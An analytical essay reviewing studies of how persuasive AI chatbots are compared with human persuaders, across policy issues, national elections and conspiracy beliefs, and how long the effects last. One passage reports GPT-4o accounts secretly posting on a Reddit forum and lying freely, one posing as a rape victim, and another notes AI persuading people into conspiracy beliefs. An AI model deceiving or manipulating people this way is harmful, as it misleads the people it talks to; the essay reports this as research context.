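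In 2024, Anthropic reported that each generation of its Claude models had written more persuasive arguments than the one before. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, summarizes that work as showing that Claude 3 was roughly as persuasive as human writers. Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts*, tested GPT-4 in an experiment with 4,955 people. GPT-4's messages about divisive American issues were about as persuasive as those of human persuasion experts, and more persuasive on some issues. Having GPT-4 imitate the language of a political party made no significant difference.

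Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that the research clearly shows AI matching ordinary persuaders a couple of years ago and beating the best ones now. Part of that gain comes from a change in what researchers tested, since the 2024 results above concern written messages and the recent ones concern conversations. In the UK experiments, GPT-4o was over 40% more persuasive in conversation than through written messages. Researchers have to test old and new models under the same conditions to show that the models themselves have improved.

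### Seven models on two issues

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, by Zhongren Chen, Joshua Kalla and Quan Le, comes fairly close to doing that. They tested seven models from four companies on 19,145 people in two rounds. In August 2025, the AI argued either for letting undocumented immigrants pay residents' tuition fees or against raising the federal minimum wage from $7.25 to $15 an hour. The main measure was the share of people who took the AI's side afterwards, with neutral answers counted as not taking its side.

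On tuition, the four August models raised that share by an average of 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a 43-second campaign video of a human advocate. On the full five-point scale, converted to 0 to 100, the effects were about 14 and 10 points. Every model beat the video, but the comparison was uneven because people could chat for up to 500 seconds and the typical chatbot wrote about 600 words. The result is good evidence that a conversation persuades better than a short advertisement, but it doesn't show that the AI argued better than the advocate.

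The minimum wage video failed to play, so the researchers used a result from their own earlier experiment, in which a similar video had shifted opinion by 9.7 points. They then reweighted that experiment's participants to resemble the new ones, which reduced the estimate to 5.9 points. The AI shifted opinion by 13.6 points, more than either figure. But comparing models across studies can mislead, because adjusting for a different mix of participants removed about 40% of the video's estimated effect.

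Chen, Kalla and Le conclude that recent gains in general capability "drive a substantial increase" in political persuasiveness, mainly because an earlier study of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had found no significant difference between AI and human persuasion. On the tuition question, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had added about 13 points, while Claude Sonnet 4 added 22.4. But nobody tested the old model alongside the new ones, so some of the increase could come from differences in the participants, the date or the set-up.

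### Grok 4 as a yardstick

For the second round, in November 2025, the researchers replaced three of the four models with newer ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved public opinion 18.7 points toward its side, GPT-5 moved it 15.6 points, Gemini 3 14.7 and Grok 4 11.8. The newer models look no more persuasive than their predecessors did in August, or even slightly less.

Grok 4's results show why that comparison fails. Nominally the same model was tested in both rounds, but its average effect on the two issues fell from about 16 points in August to 12 in November. The AI argued the same side of each issue with everyone in August but argued against each participant's stated view in November, so both the audience and the positions changed.

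Comparing each model with Grok 4 can also help correct for the change. The table below gives each model's lead over Grok 4 in the same round, using only the positions that the AI argued in August.

| Company and models | Tuition, August | Tuition, November | Minimum wage, August | Minimum wage, November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Claude Sonnet 4, then Sonnet 4.5 | 3.6 | 12.3 | 3.2 | 6.0 |
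| OpenAI: GPT-4.1, then GPT-5 | 0.2 | 3.4 | −1.0 | 3.8 |
| Google: Gemini 2.5 Flash, then Gemini 3 | 2.1 | 6.1 | 1.4 | 3.2 |

*Lead over Grok 4 in percentage points of people who took the AI's side, calculated from the results of Chen, Kalla and Le.*

The lead widened in all six cases, by about 4 points on average. On the full five-point scale, it widened in five of the six, by an average of about 2 points out of 100. So the newer models are probably more persuasive than the ones they replaced.

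There is a fair amount of doubt about this conclusion. Each lead has a margin of error of up to four points in August and six in November, and all of them depend on the same Grok results, so if Grok 4 did badly by chance in one round, every gap in that round would widen. Everyone in the November comparison also began on the other side, which left more people to win over and could have widened the differences between models. Google's two entries differ in class as well as generation, since the first is a small, cheap model and the second is a flagship.

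Even if newer models are more persuasive, general capability may not be the cause. Grok 4 answered 50.7% of the questions on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of expert knowledge, roughly double the score of OpenAI's o3 from three months earlier. But it was the least persuasive model in November and close to the bottom in August, while Claude models came first on both issues in both rounds. A company's choices in post-training could easily matter more than general capability, as they seem to have done for the two versions of GPT-4o in the UK experiments.

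### AI against champions and canvassers

Short videos and amateur persuaders are both weak comparisons. Schoenegger and colleagues used a slightly stronger one by giving human persuaders a financial incentive. The persuaders tried to steer people towards either the right or the wrong answer in an online quiz, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet outdid them at both. Quiz answers are very different from political opinions, though, since few people are attached to one answer before they start.

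*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* reports a much harder test. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 295 human persuaders to argue for ten positions on British policy, including keeping the monarchy, legalising assisted suicide and returning the Parthenon Marbles. The people they tried to persuade did not know whether they were talking to a person or an AI.

The human side had several kinds of persuader:

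- Ordinary members of the public, recruited through Prolific.
- Winners of a four-round online persuasion tournament. They learned after each round only whether they had gone through.
- Debaters who had competed at world championships. Each held about five practice conversations beforehand, which took roughly an hour and a half.
- Nineteen canvassers from a British fundraising firm, with a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers. They earned £140 an hour, received the issues a week in advance and competed for prizes.

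The researchers offered the expert persuaders £1,000 bonuses and let them research their arguments. The AI models had the fact-heavy information prompt from the earlier UK experiments.

The AI was more persuasive than every human group. Tadepalli puts its lead over the debaters and the canvassers at about 5 points. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate a lead of 5.9 points over the canvassers alone (interval 4.3 to 7.5). The canvassers moved opinion by 6.9 points, so the AI moved it by nearly 13. In the first two studies, people dropped out of conversations with humans slightly more often than conversations with the AI, but the AI stayed ahead even under pessimistic assumptions about the missing answers.

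Forty-three of the debaters then came back for coaching. They could chat with the AI that had beaten them and read its instructions. They could also review their old conversations, see how much each one had changed the other person's opinion, and check what the AI would have written at any point. This was the first feedback they had received on how persuasive they were. They improved but still finished 4.1 points behind the AI.

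The medium is a more plausible explanation for that result than lazy or unprepared humans. Debaters and canvassers are used to speaking, but here they had to type to a stranger and could not start a reply while the other person was writing. They also could not paste in prepared text, because the researchers had turned off copying and pasting to keep AI-written answers out of the human conversations. The researchers acknowledge that this may have slowed people down, and that a friend or a trusted local figure might do better than any of the strangers they hired.

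Linch thinks that AI is still better than an ordinary person but worse than an ordinary professional at persuasion in a broad sense, which includes building relationships, holding the attention of crowds and inventing new ideologies. Linch bases this estimate more on the scarcity of visible effects in the world than on the experiments. The estimate is compatible with the result of the contest with the debaters, which tested a narrower skill.

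The kind of test can matter more than the choice of model. Linch describes how OpenAI asked contractors to rate arguments by GPT-4o against ones from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. GPT-4o ranked at about the 78th percentile. When researchers in Zurich secretly let GPT-4o post on the forum itself, it reached the 98th percentile. The second figure measures changed minds instead of rated quality, and the accounts lied freely, with one posing as a rape victim. Linch takes the gap as a sign that experiments with ethical limits underestimate what a model could do for someone who ignores them. That seems right, although this single case can't show by how much.

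### GPT-4o beside its successors

The six AI models in the expert study ranged from GPT-4o, which OpenAI first released in 2024, to GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 from 2026. This is the most direct comparison of generations so far described. Claude Opus 4.6 was consistently the most persuasive. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 462*, puts it at the top together with the older Claude Opus 4.1, followed by a group containing GPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.20. (Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, but Chen, Kalla and Le also found Claude models the most persuasive.)

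If GPT-4o belongs in the same group as GPT-5.4, OpenAI's progress between the two models did little to make them more persuasive. But Clark's ranking gives no figures and doesn't separate the two. The researchers also used different sets of models in different studies, so the ranking partly compares models tested on different people. The name GPT-4o also covers several versions, some more persuasive than others.

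The effect sizes also show no sign of a large jump in persuasiveness between early 2025 and early 2026. In the earlier UK experiments, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinion by roughly 15 points when it had the information prompt. The models tested against the canvassers had the same prompt and also argued about British policies with people from Prolific, and they moved opinion by about 13 points. The lower figure doesn't mean that persuasion has got worse, because the issues were different and included several, such as immigration and the monarchy, on which many people made up their minds long ago. But a large improvement would have been hard to miss even with these differences.

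Linch reasonably complains that research on persuasion lags well behind the models on the market. The last conversations in the expert study took place in May 2026.

### Making the AI type like a person

To find out why the AI won, Hackenburg and colleagues added a condition in which it had to reply about as slowly as the debaters and keep its messages to the same average length. The debaters had taken about 92 seconds to reply and written about 51 words per message.

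The waiting was easy to arrange, but the models were bad at following instructions about length. Some kept writing too much and others too little. The researchers therefore corrected the average as they went along, setting a new target every day:

next target = (51 − share of conversations done × average length so far) ÷ (1 − share done)

If a model's messages had averaged 61 words halfway through, its target for the rest became (51 − 0.5 × 61) ÷ 0.5, or 41 words, to bring the overall average to 51.

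Under these limits, the AI's lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to 0.0. It made about 12 fact-checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37. People also rated the slower AI nearly 12 points lower for the strength of its arguments and for how much they had learned. Their ratings for feeling understood and for enjoyment fell about half as much, but they found the slower AI more human.

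The study's most informative result is that an AI with no advantage in speed or length argued about as well as a coached champion debater. That doesn't fit the idea that AI has a method of persuasion that people lack. But AI would still have its advantage in a real campaign, because no campaign would make its chatbot wait 92 seconds between messages.

The test changed both length and speed, so we can't tell which mattered more. A 51-word message has less room for facts, but also less room to explain them, give an example or answer an objection properly. Long pauses may bore people or make them suspect that the other side is struggling. The drop in claims is the most obvious explanation for the lost lead, but the experiment didn't isolate its effect.

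The debaters typed 51 words every 92 seconds, or about 33 a minute, including the time they spent reading and thinking. People talk several times faster than that. Typing may therefore account for much of their handicap, and a debater on the telephone might again be as persuasive as an AI that has to speak at a normal pace. Hackenburg and colleagues leave this open, and note that face-to-face conversation differs from text in many other ways, including rapport and the speaker's standing.

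### The dispute over information

In the expert study, the number of claims accounts for 89% of the variation in average persuasive effect across the groups of human and AI persuaders. The fit is about as close among the humans alone. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers found no significant difference between AI and human persuaders.

The 89% describes group averages, which hide most of the differences between individuals, so it doesn't mean that counting claims would predict how far a particular person moves. The figure for the AI groups alone, 90%, also includes the slowed-down AI, which made far fewer claims and persuaded less, and this may account for a good part of the correlation. As in the earlier UK experiments, nobody randomly assigned the number of claims by itself.

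Chen, Kalla and Le tested the same explanation in a different way and were not convinced by it. They gave half of their chatbots the information prompt copied from the UK experiments and the other half a plain instruction to persuade. In August, the information prompt led to a shift of 19.6 points on tuition and 13.9 on the minimum wage, compared with 21.0 and 13.3 for the plain prompt. The November results were similar, and they conclude that the information prompt has no overall advantage.

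Some of this disagreement comes from how the studies measured persuasion. The UK researchers measured how far people moved along a scale, and the information prompt moved them 2.3 points out of 100 more than the basic prompt did. Chen, Kalla and Le mainly counted how many people ended up on the AI's side. They also report results on their full five-point scale, where the information prompt did better on both issues in both rounds, by 0.1 to 1.6 points out of 100 and by about 0.9 on average. That gain is smaller than the UK one but hardly contradicts it.

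The rest of the disagreement is mostly about OpenAI's models. The prompt cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4 points to 11.0 and GPT-4.1's from 17.1 to 12.7. It raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's effect from 17.4 to 20.3 and, in the same round, Grok 4's from 10.4 to 13.7. The effect rose for Google's older model and fell for its newer one. An overall average of zero can therefore hide real gains for some models and real losses for others. The drop for OpenAI's models is unlikely to be chance, since it occurred in two separate GPT models, but the same prompt had worked well for OpenAI's models in the UK.

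Chen, Kalla and Le had one AI model read samples of the conversations and suggest ten persuasion strategies. Another model rated all 4,790 November conversations from 1 to 5 on each strategy. With the plain prompt, GPT-5 was unusually likely to urge people to act, for example by signing a petition or calling a representative. Of the ten strategies, these appeals had the strongest link with opinion change, while citing sources and numbers had almost no link. Arguing with people and hedging were both linked to smaller changes.

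These links are weak evidence about what persuades, because a change of opinion can produce the strategy. A chatbot is more likely to suggest a petition to someone who has already changed their mind, and to argue with someone who hasn't. The researchers call the results exploratory and say that receptive people may have drawn out different behavior. A rating from 1 to 5 is also an imprecise measure of information, since a conversation with 15 solid facts and one with 40 might both get a 5.

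Conviction is another possible explanation. Schoenegger and colleagues analysed the language in their quiz study and suggest that Claude may have persuaded better because it expressed more certainty than people did. That would fit the poor results for hedging, and an AI that lists facts without hesitation probably sounds certain too. The speed test can't separate the effect of facts from that of certainty, because a short message leaves less room for both.

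Most of the evidence can be explained if information accounts for much of AI's lead over people but much less of the differences between modern models. Unlike GPT-5, a person typing 33 words a minute runs short of facts to offer. In November, GPT-5 wrote a median of 1,096 words per conversation, compared with 769 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but persuaded fewer people. Telling a model that already writes this much to supply more information may make its best points harder to notice.

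### Whether volume has a limit

If AI persuades better by saying more, people's reading speed and attention should eventually limit how persuasive it can become. This is an inference from the experiments, because the researchers slowed the AI down but did not keep adding claims to see when more claims stopped helping.

The speed test gives an idea of how quickly the gains might shrink. If the drop from 37 claims to 12 caused the whole loss of 4.1 points, and each doubling of claims has the same effect, as in Hackenburg and colleagues' model, then each doubling adds about 2.5 points. Going from 12 claims to 24 would add 0.21 points per extra claim, while going from 37 to 74 would add only 0.07.

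The typical conversation in that study lasted 14 minutes, long enough to read 2,800 words at 200 words a minute if the person did nothing else. Fitting in 74 claims would require one every 38 words, and 148 claims would require one every 19. Text that dense would be closer to a list of statistics than a conversation, and few people would finish it. The formula would presumably stop holding well before that point.

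Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters* draws the opposite conclusion. It argues that AI wins because of its wide knowledge and fast replies, and that it will become still more persuasive because both keep improving. The point about knowledge is fair, since a model that knows more can pick better facts. But chatbots already write faster than people read, so even faster replies give the reader nothing extra.

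Even if making more claims stopped helping, models could still become more persuasive in other ways. In the earlier UK experiments, using a reward model to choose better replies added 2.3 points to the Llama models' persuasive effect, with only about one extra claim per conversation. Greater accuracy might also help, at least with readers who check. In the expert study, some models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate.

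Repeating the speed test with each new generation of models would help settle the question. If later models beat coached debaters at 51 words per message and 92 seconds per reply, they would be getting better at choosing what to say. If they kept matching the debaters, most of AI's advantage would still come from saying more in the same time.

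## Whether entrenched opinions resist AI

Few people consider their opinion on where the Parthenon Marbles belong part of their identity, so a large shift on that question is weak evidence about firmly held opinions. Presidential elections are a harder test, because most voters already know something about the candidates and many have felt loyal to one party for years.

### The smaller effect in the United States

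Lin, Czarnek and colleagues ran similar experiments before three national elections, described in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (*Nature*, December 2025). In the American experiment, 2,306 people rated their preference on a scale from 0 (Kamala Harris) to 100 (Donald Trump). Each then exchanged three rounds of messages with an AI that argued for one of the two candidates, chosen at random, and rated their preference again. The candidates were Mark Carney and Pierre Poilievre in the Canadian experiment, and Rafał Trzaskowski and Karol Nawrocki in the Polish one.

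| Election | Gap between the two AI groups, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 2.88 | 2.02 to 3.74 |
| Canada, 2025 | 10.05 | 7.52 to 12.57 |
| Poland, 2025 | 9.94 | 6.68 to 13.20 |

*Difference in final candidate preference between people who talked to one candidate's AI and people who talked to the rival's. The Canadian and Polish figures are for the standard instructions.*

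These experiments had no control group, so the figures measure the gap between two groups that the AI pushed in opposite directions, rather than persuasive effects in the usual sense. In Canada and Poland, each AI moved people towards its own candidate by half the gap, or about 5 points. In the United States, half the gap is about 1.4 points, close to the 1.2 points that Coppock and colleagues found for an ordinary campaign advertisement, though the two studies used different scales.

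Vargiu and Nai (2025) write in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that the American conversations increased support for a candidate by 2 to 3 points, more than the average advertisement. They seem to attribute the combined effect of two AIs to one. The researchers themselves are more cautious. They say in their published correspondence with the paper's referees, *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (Rand, 2025), that the effects were not much larger than those of traditional advertisements, particularly in the US.

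Lin and colleagues found much larger effects on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise and regulate psychedelic drugs. They divided 501 people by their starting opinion. Strong opponents either talked with an AI that argued for the measure or joined a control group, and the AI raised their support by 14.8 points (interval 6.0 to 23.7). Strong supporters talked with an AI that argued against it, which lowered their support by 5.6 points. People without an extreme view talked with one AI or the other, and the two groups ended 22.7 points apart, an average shift of about 11 points per AI.

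The strong opponents therefore moved at least as far as people with moderate views. That analysis included only 99 people, so the estimate is imprecise, but it counts against the idea that an extreme rating makes an opinion immovable. Many of these people may have resembled Bob, who rated a proposal at 3 on the day he first heard of it. The strong opponents also didn't become supporters. The researchers' fitted model gives someone who started at 5 a final rating of about 9 in the control group and 23 after talking to the AI, which is still clear opposition.

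The change stayed close to the subject of the conversation. Strong opponents became 17 points more favourable to legalising psychedelics in general, but their views on cannabis did not change significantly.

### What could explain the gap

The difference between the American result and the other two is far too large to be due to chance. But the studies took place in different countries, and the researchers changed parts of the design from one experiment to the next.

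One change was that everyone in Canada and Poland discussed policy, while half of the Americans discussed a candidate's character, which was less persuasive. The researchers' figures imply a gap of about 3.8 points for the Americans who discussed policy and 1.9 for those who discussed character. Removing the character conversations therefore reduces the seven-point difference by less than a point.

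The American AI was also told both to win people over to its candidate and to make the other candidate's supporters less likely to vote. Rand suggests that this may have produced mixed messages. That could have weakened the American effect, but nobody has tested by how much.

He also suggests that two-party contests leave less room for persuasion than elections with several serious candidates. The Polish data allow a rough check, because Lin and colleagues asked the same participants how they would vote in the first round, with its full list of candidates, and in a runoff between the two leading candidates. The effects were larger in the runoff, where the pro-Nawrocki AI's effect on Nawrocki's share of the vote was 13.3 percentage points, compared with 6.3 in the first round. This result doesn't favor the explanation, although a hypothetical runoff is hardly the same as living in a two-party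 system for decades.

Timing doesn't explain much of why the effects were larger in Canada and Poland either. The American conversations took place two months or more before election day. The researchers added the Canadian and Polish experiments after receiving referees' comments in April 2025, so those conversations took place within weeks of voting. Opinions usually harden as an election approaches, so timing should have made the Canadian and Polish effects smaller.

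The participants' attitudes to AI don't explain the gap. People who trust AI more tend to move further, but the Canadians reported less trust in it than the Americans did (42 out of 100 versus 54) and still moved much more. Average interest in politics was similar in all three countries.

The American preferences were more stable in general, not only when an AI pushed in a particular direction. In the American experiment, people's first rating and which AI they met explain 94% of the variation in their final ratings, compared with about 79% in Canada and Poland. These figures imply a typical unexplained movement, in either direction, of about 11 points for an American and 17 for a Canadian or a Pole. Part of this difference comes from the scale, because many Americans started at exactly 0 or 100, where a rating can only move one way.

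Lin and colleagues also asked the Americans how warmly they felt towards Democrats and Republicans, and the conversations made almost no difference. People who had talked to the pro-Harris AI and people who had talked to the pro-Trump AI differed by 0.0 points in their feelings about Democrats and 0.3 about Republicans, and the intervals rule out gaps much larger than one point. A conversation could slightly shift somebody's preference between the candidates without much effect on their feelings about the parties. But the AI was arguing about candidates, and an AI that tried to change how people felt about a party might have had more success.

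### Familiarity or loyalty

American voters' opinions could be entrenched because the voters already know so much about the candidates or because they are committed to a side. Someone who has merely heard all the usual arguments might still respond to a new one from an AI, whereas a loyal partisan might dismiss it.

Rand favors familiarity as the explanation. Americans had already heard a great deal about Trump, and somewhat less about Harris, so the AI had fewer new facts to offer them. When Lin and colleagues told the AI to persuade without facts and evidence, the gap between the two groups fell from 10.0 to 4.2 points in Canada and from 9.9 to 2.2 in Poland, which fits this explanation. If AI persuades mostly by giving people new information, it should have less effect on opinions of a candidate who has dominated the news for nine years.

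The no-facts instructions forbade rationality and critical thinking as well as facts, and one referee objected that the prompt was "extremely lobotomizing". In one resulting message, the AI compares the economy to a ship in turbulent waters and then to a garden. The experiment is good evidence that substantial arguments persuade better than pleasant metaphors, but weaker evidence that facts persuade because they are new.

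Rand takes the same results as evidence against theories of politically motivated reasoning, which hold that people's loyalties blind them to facts that challenge their side. In these experiments, facts favoring a candidate changed the preferences of the other candidate's supporters more than those of the candidate's own supporters. That counts against a strong version of the theory, in which partisans ignore unwelcome facts altogether, but the American result fits a weaker version quite well, in which partisans discount such facts heavily.

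In exploratory analyses, Lin and colleagues consistently found smaller effects among people who were more involved in politics, although the AI still had a significant effect on them. This finding doesn't separate the two explanations, because people who follow politics closely tend to be both better informed and more partisan. An experiment could separate them by measuring voters' knowledge and loyalty, then giving them true but little-known information about candidates they know well.

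On the present evidence, the American preferences were probably harder to move, and differences in design explain only a small part of the gap. No one yet knows how much of the resistance came from knowledge and how much from loyalty.

### Why initial opponents move further

Other experiments seem to show the opposite, because people who begin by disagreeing with the AI usually change their ratings most. Hackenburg and colleagues report that conversations in the UK experiments moved initial opponents by an average of 15.2 points, compared with 9.4 for all participants. They estimate that the strongest combination of methods would move opponents by 26.5 points.

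In the expert study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, 48% of people who initially opposed the AI's position supported it by the end of the conversation. When the persuaders were human, between 24% and 34% of initial opponents changed sides, depending on the group of persuaders.

These numbers are impressive, but they don't show that AI overcomes entrenched opinions. Opponents have more room to move. Suppose that every participant, whatever they believe, closes the same share of the distance between their starting rating and 100:

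movement = share × (100 − starting rating)

If the average opponent in the UK experiments started at 30, a movement of 15.2 points is 22% of the 70 points available. If the average participant started at about 57, which is plausible for issues with moderate public support, the same share gives the average movement of 9.4 points. The rule therefore reproduces both results without assuming that opponents are more or less open to persuasion than anyone else.

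A lack of room to move also fits the expert study fairly well. AI's advantage over human persuaders was 8.7 points among people at the 25th percentile of starting agreement and 3.7 points at the 75th, so it was 2.4 times as large in the first group. If those percentiles correspond to ratings of about 30 and 70, the first group also had 2.3 times as much room to move. The researchers acknowledge that a lack of room may partly explain the difference.

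The American election result stands out under the same calculation. Bailey and Torres cite a 3.9-point move towards Harris among likely Trump voters, who could have moved almost the whole length of the scale.

| Group | Assumed starting rating | Movement towards the AI's side | Share of the available distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial opponents in the UK experiments | 30 | 15.2 points | 22% |
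| Strong opponents of the psychedelics measure | 5 | 14.8 points | 16% |
| Likely Trump voters who met the pro-Harris AI | 5 | 3.9 points | 4% |

*Ratings run from 0 to 100, with 100 as full agreement with the AI's side.*

The exact starting points matter little. If the Trump voters had started at 20 instead of 5, they would have covered 5% of the distance. They moved about a quarter as far as strong opponents of an unfamiliar ballot measure did with the same room to move. This is probably the best evidence so far that some political opinions resist AI. The comparison is still rough, because the studies differed in many other ways and only two of the three rows compare people with a control group.

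The share of opponents who changed sides also depends on how many were only mildly opposed, with ratings around 40. If opponents' ratings were spread evenly between 0 and 50 and everyone moved up 15 points, 30% would change sides, all of whom would have started above 35.

The 48% also includes people whose answers would have drifted across the line anyway. The comparison with human persuaders is more informative because drift affects both groups. AI converted 16.5 percentage points more of the opponents than humans did (interval 12.9 to 20.1), which is good evidence that it was better at persuading this mixture of mild and strong opponents.

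The choice of issues probably helped the persuaders too. In the expert study, the debaters voted for the positions they expected to argue most persuasively, and the AI argued for the same ten. The UK experiments eventually covered about 700 positions, including some on immigration and national security, so selection is less of a worry there. But Hackenburg and colleagues removed topics that referred to individual people, which excluded opinions about politicians, and those hardly moved in the American election experiment.

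What participants knew about the AI may also matter. Rand says that Lin and colleagues told people the AI was neutral and the purpose was to see how humans and AI interact. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a press release about the study, states instead that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them. If Rand is right, committed partisans had less reason to be on their guard than they would with a rival campaign's chatbot.

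### Polarised policies and conspiracy beliefs

*LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) reports three preregistered experiments with 4,829 people, in which AI-written messages changed attitudes even on polarised policies such as a ban on assault weapons and a carbon tax. But a policy can be polarised, with the average Democrat and the average Republican far apart, while many people in both parties have given it little thought and have no fixed opinion.

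In two studies on controversial American issues, Argyle, Busby and colleagues compared a generic message with messages tailored to the individual and with interactive ones that encouraged people to think the question through (*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, 2025). Neither the tailored nor the interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than the generic one. In the UK, by contrast, conversation was more persuasive than a static message, by about 3 points or more.

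Entrenchment might explain the difference. On a controversial subject, people have often already heard the answers to their objections, so raising those objections with an AI may add little. But Argyle and colleagues didn't compare controversial issues with milder ones, and "not clearly more persuasive" is compatible with a modest benefit. Hackenburg and colleagues say their result contrasts sharply with those of recent smaller studies, so study size may be part of the explanation.

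The most surprising evidence that AI can change entrenched opinions comes from research on conspiracy theories rather than ordinary politics. In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand published experiments in which people who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with GPT-4. The conversations weakened these beliefs, even among apparently entrenched believers, although many researchers had assumed that evidence could hardly change them. Rand describes the effects as similar in size to those in the Canadian and Polish election experiments and far larger than those in the American one. GPT-4 was ineffective when the researchers told it to argue without evidence.

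Evidence may work against conspiracy theories because they are claims about what happened. Someone who thinks the government staged an attack usually has particular reasons, such as an odd detail in a photograph, and an AI with wide knowledge can answer each of them. Party preference depends partly on values and loyalties, which evidence of this kind cannot refute. The conspiracy experiments are therefore good evidence that people can give up firmly held factual beliefs, but much weaker evidence about party loyalty.

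AI may not need the truth on its side to move entrenched beliefs. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* cites other work in which AI persuaded people to adopt conspiracy beliefs. This is a different task from changing an entrenched belief, since those people did not start out firmly committed to the theory. Still, it means that truth alone can't explain why debunking succeeds, and an AI that can supply convincing evidence against a conspiracy theory can presumably supply convincing-looking evidence for one.

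### Signs of backfire

The experiments give little sign that AI persuasion backfires by pushing entrenched partisans further from the position the AI supports. If it did, a campaign that sent chatbots to its opponents would help the other side. On average, initial opponents moved towards the AI's position in all three national elections, on the ballot measure and on the British policies.

The American AI was less successful at discouraging opponents from voting. Their stated likelihood of voting didn't change significantly in either direction.

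Lin and colleagues report one result that looks like backfire. When the pro-Nawrocki AI had to argue without facts, people who already supported Nawrocki moved 3.3 points towards his rival (interval 0.9 to 5.7). Lin and colleagues write in the supplement that the AI "actually caused" this shift. That claim is too strong, because the figure compares the same people before and after the conversation, without a control group.

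Ratings that start near the top of the scale tend to fall through ordinary drift, and Lin and colleagues give this explanation for a similar fall in voting likelihood among people who had started at 100%. Weak arguments may put some supporters off, but that differs from the usual worry about backfire, which is that opponents will dig in when somebody challenges them.

An average gain can still hide a minority who moved away from the AI's side. If 80% of a candidate's opponents moved 6 points towards the AI's side and 20% moved 5 points away, the average would be a gain of 3.8 points, almost the same as the result for likely Trump voters. The published averages can't rule out such a minority, but they make widespread backfire unlikely.

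### Whether better models gain less on hardened issues

If entrenched opinions limit persuasion, making a model larger or more capable might add less on hardened issues than on unfamiliar ones. The answer can depend on whether the gain is measured in points or as a percentage. For example, a larger model might raise the persuasive effect from 8 points to 12 on an unfamiliar policy and from 2 points to 3 on a hardened one. The gain in points would be four times as large on the unfamiliar policy, but the percentage gain would be 50% on both.

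Someone counting votes needs the absolute figure, and by that measure a larger model would be a poor investment on the hardened issue. The proportional figure is more useful for judging whether entrenchment reduces a better model's relative advantage. In this example it doesn't, because the effects of both models are three-quarters smaller on the hardened issue.

In the single-message study of 24 models, the gain in persuasion from model size varied between the ten issues, which ranged from affirmative action to veterans' healthcare. A smaller gain on an issue does not necessarily mean that opinions on it were more entrenched, because the study did not measure how firmly people held their views. The issues also differ in many other ways, including how much useful evidence a model can find for the assigned side.

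The slopes for single issues are also much less certain than the average. Across all ten issues, the slope was 1.26 points, with a margin of error of about 0.6. With a tenth of the readers, sampling error alone could make the margin for one issue roughly three times as wide, or nearly 2 points either way, which is larger than the 1.26-point slope.

The comparison of newer and older models by Chen, Kalla and Le offers a hint that entrenched opinions resist AI. The newer models extended their lead over Grok 4 by an average of 5.3 percentage points on tuition fees for undocumented immigrants and 3.1 on the minimum wage, where opinions may well be firmer because Americans have argued about it for generations. But the difference of about 2 points is well within the margin of error, and two issues are far too few to establish a pattern.

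Lin and colleagues come closer to the right design because they randomly assigned participants to different models. Canadians talked to a GPT, DeepSeek or Llama model, and Poles to GPT or DeepSeek. The models did not differ significantly in average persuasiveness, although the comparisons had margins of error of about 6 points. In Poland, there was some sign that the difference between the models depended on participants' starting preference (p = 0.03). But the preference scale runs from one candidate to the other, so committed supporters of each are at opposite ends. The test can show whether one model does better with Nawrocki's supporters than with Trzaskowski's, but not whether it does better with people who hold firm opinions than with people who hold weak ones.

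The expert study compares AI with less effective human persuaders, which is a rough substitute for comparing newer models with older ones. AI's advantage was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about the issue (the 25th percentile) and 5.4 points among those who knew more (the 75th). Greater skill therefore made somewhat less difference with informed people, but still more than three-quarters as much. Knowledge is only one part of entrenchment, and the differences between AI and a human typist may not be the same as those between a new model and an old one.

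No published experiment has reported whether the difference in persuasion between more and less capable models depends on how certain people are or how important the issue is to them. One reason may be that such an experiment would need many participants. Suppose that a better model adds 3 points among people who are unsure of their opinion and 1.5 among people who are certain. If unexplained movement is about 17 points, as it was in Canada, an experiment would need about 4,000 people in each of the four groups, or 16,000 altogether, to detect that difference four times in five.

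The UK experiments were large enough to test whether better models lose their advantage on firm opinions. If their public data include the participants' answers about confidence and importance, somebody could run that test without any new conversations.

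## How long the changes last and whether people act on them

In the expert study, nearly half of the initial opponents supported the AI's position within minutes of the conversation ending. But a campaign needs people to keep their new opinion until polling day and then act on it. Several research teams have followed up with their participants weeks or months later, and a few have tested whether AI can get people to sign a petition or give money.

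### What remains after weeks or months

| Study and subject | Delay | Immediate effect | Remaining effect | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Velez and colleagues, social media | 3 weeks | 0.17 SD | 0.10 SD | 60% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, British policies | 1 month | 9 to 10 points | 3 to 4 points | 36% to 42% |
| Chen and colleagues, tuition fees | 5 weeks | 13 points | 5 points | About 40% |
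| Lin and colleagues, US presidential candidates | Over a month | 2.9 points | 0.7 points, not significant | 26% or 34%, depending on method |
| Costello, Pennycook and Rand, conspiracy beliefs | 2 months | About 0.45 SD in trials of this kind | No clear sign of fading | Most or all |
| *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, AI persuaders | 5 to 10 months | 12.9 points | 1.9 points | 14% |
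| The same study, human persuaders | 5 to 10 months | 7.3 points | 0.4 points, not significant | 5% |

*SD = standard deviations. Chen and colleagues' points are shares of people, and Lin and colleagues' are the gap between two groups that heard opposite sides. The other points are on a 0-to-100 scale.*

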